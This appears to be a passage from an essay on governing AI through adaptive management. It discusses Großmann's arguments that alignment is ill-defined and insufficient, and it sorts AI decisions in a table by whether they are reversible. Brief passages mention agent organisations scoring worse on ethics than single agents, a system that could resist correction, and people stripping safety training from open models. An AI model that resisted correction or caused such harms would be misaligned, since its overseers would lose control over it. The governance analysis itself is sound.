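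Researchers can also measure the shift in values. If they assign people to the two policies at random and ask about their values before and after, any growing difference between the groups is probably due to the policies. The medical trial could easily include these questions. The comparison gets harder once everyone uses AI and opinions spread between the groups. It also shows only how far values have moved, not whether the change is for the better. The panel would still have to decide whether to judge a policy by people's old values, by their new ones, or by whether they are glad of the change after hearing how it came about.

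Großmann argues that critics can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as "unintended", so a charge of misalignment means little unless someone fixed the target in advance. This favours adaptive management, in which managers set objectives at the start of each cycle and revise them openly at the end, so the charge can be tested within the cycle. The revision is still vulnerable, because the people who take part have lived with the system for a year and it may have changed their values.

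Performative target shift is part of Großmann's wider argument that alignment has no well-defined target, is not solvable where the target is clear, and is not sufficient where it seems solvable.

The case against solvability is partly mathematical. For sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide whether the system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input, and no finite set of observations can certify that it does. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI hope to prove quantitative limits on risk by checking a system against a specification and a model of the world. Großmann replies that such a proof is only as good as the specification and the world model. Others object that approximate alignment is good enough. The reply is that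 rare failures add up when millions of people use a system.

None of this is a strong objection to adaptive management in particular. Fisheries managers have never had a guarantee covering every possible state of the sea, and the method exists because such guarantees aren't available. The mathematics is a much bigger problem for anyone who hopes to certify a model once and then stop monitoring it. It matters to adaptive managers mainly where a single failure would be unacceptable, and they already had reason to avoid experiments there.

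The claim that alignment is not sufficient has more practical consequences. In one study that Großmann describes, researchers built organisations of several AI agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations achieved business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the evidence that aligned agents can form a misaligned organisation is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason to monitor a hospital that uses AI and not just the model it uses. Compliance scores like OpenAI's would miss a harm that arises only when several systems and people interact.

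Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a *normal technology*, expect people and institutions to keep mediating its effects. Großmann agrees but adds that institutions also adapt to AI, and may create new risks in doing so. On this view, safety is a continuing process in which people watch the effects of AI after deployment and repeatedly reconsider which uses to restrict. This process is adaptive in the broad sense but, like most proposals for governing AI, it lacks the rival predictions and triggers.

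### Which decisions about AI qualify

The premises fail in different places, so the useful question is which decisions satisfy all six. The table gives a rough sorting.

| Decision | Does it meet the conditions? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How a chatbot answers medical questions that aren't emergencies | Yes | The developer can reverse the rule, and clinic records show its effects |
| Which routine office tasks an AI agent may do without asking | Yes | Errors are frequent enough to study and mostly easy to undo |
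| When a model's abilities call for stricter safeguards | With better institutions | Tests are hard to interpret, and outsiders see too little of the evidence |
| How a companion chatbot should treat lonely people | With better institutions | Effects are slow, and the chatbot may change what users want |
| When all the leading developers should slow down | With better institutions | Nobody has authority over all of them |
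| Whether to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon | No | The developer can't recall the copies |
| Whether to give broad control to a system that could resist correction | No | There may be no second attempt |
| Whether a chatbot should help people to obtain an abortion | No, as a question of principle | People would still disagree if they knew every effect |

For decisions that already qualify, the main obstacle is willingness. Howell (2024) argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new AI applications, and favours rules for particular uses together with ways of redressing harm. That approach suits an experiment on medical answers, because the people who get the worse policy bear the harm while everyone else benefits from what is learned. It would do little to justify an experiment whose victims nobody could compensate.

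The middle group needs different institutions for different decisions. A safeguard threshold needs evaluators who can see the evidence and publish their interpretation, and a definition clear enough that they and the developer would usually agree on whether a model has crossed it. Companion chatbots need an independent panel that follows the same users for years, including some who stop using the chatbots. A joint slowdown needs an agreement between companies, and probably between governments, on which results would start and end it. The panel is the easiest of the three to set up because it requires money and patience but doesn't need rival companies to agree.

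Developers can still learn before they make an irreversible decision. A company can offer a model through its own servers and study how people use it before deciding whether to let anyone download it. But publication is still a one-time decision, and research that Großmann cites found that people can remove the safety training from such models relatively easily. Precaution is the better guide for that decision. Anthropic's risk report, to its credit, assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

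The abortion case is different because a trial could settle at most part of the dispute, however safe or fast it was. A developer could and should test how various answers affect people's health, since some of the dispute may be about that. The rest needs a vote, a law or separate defaults, and more health data would not help anyone choose among those.
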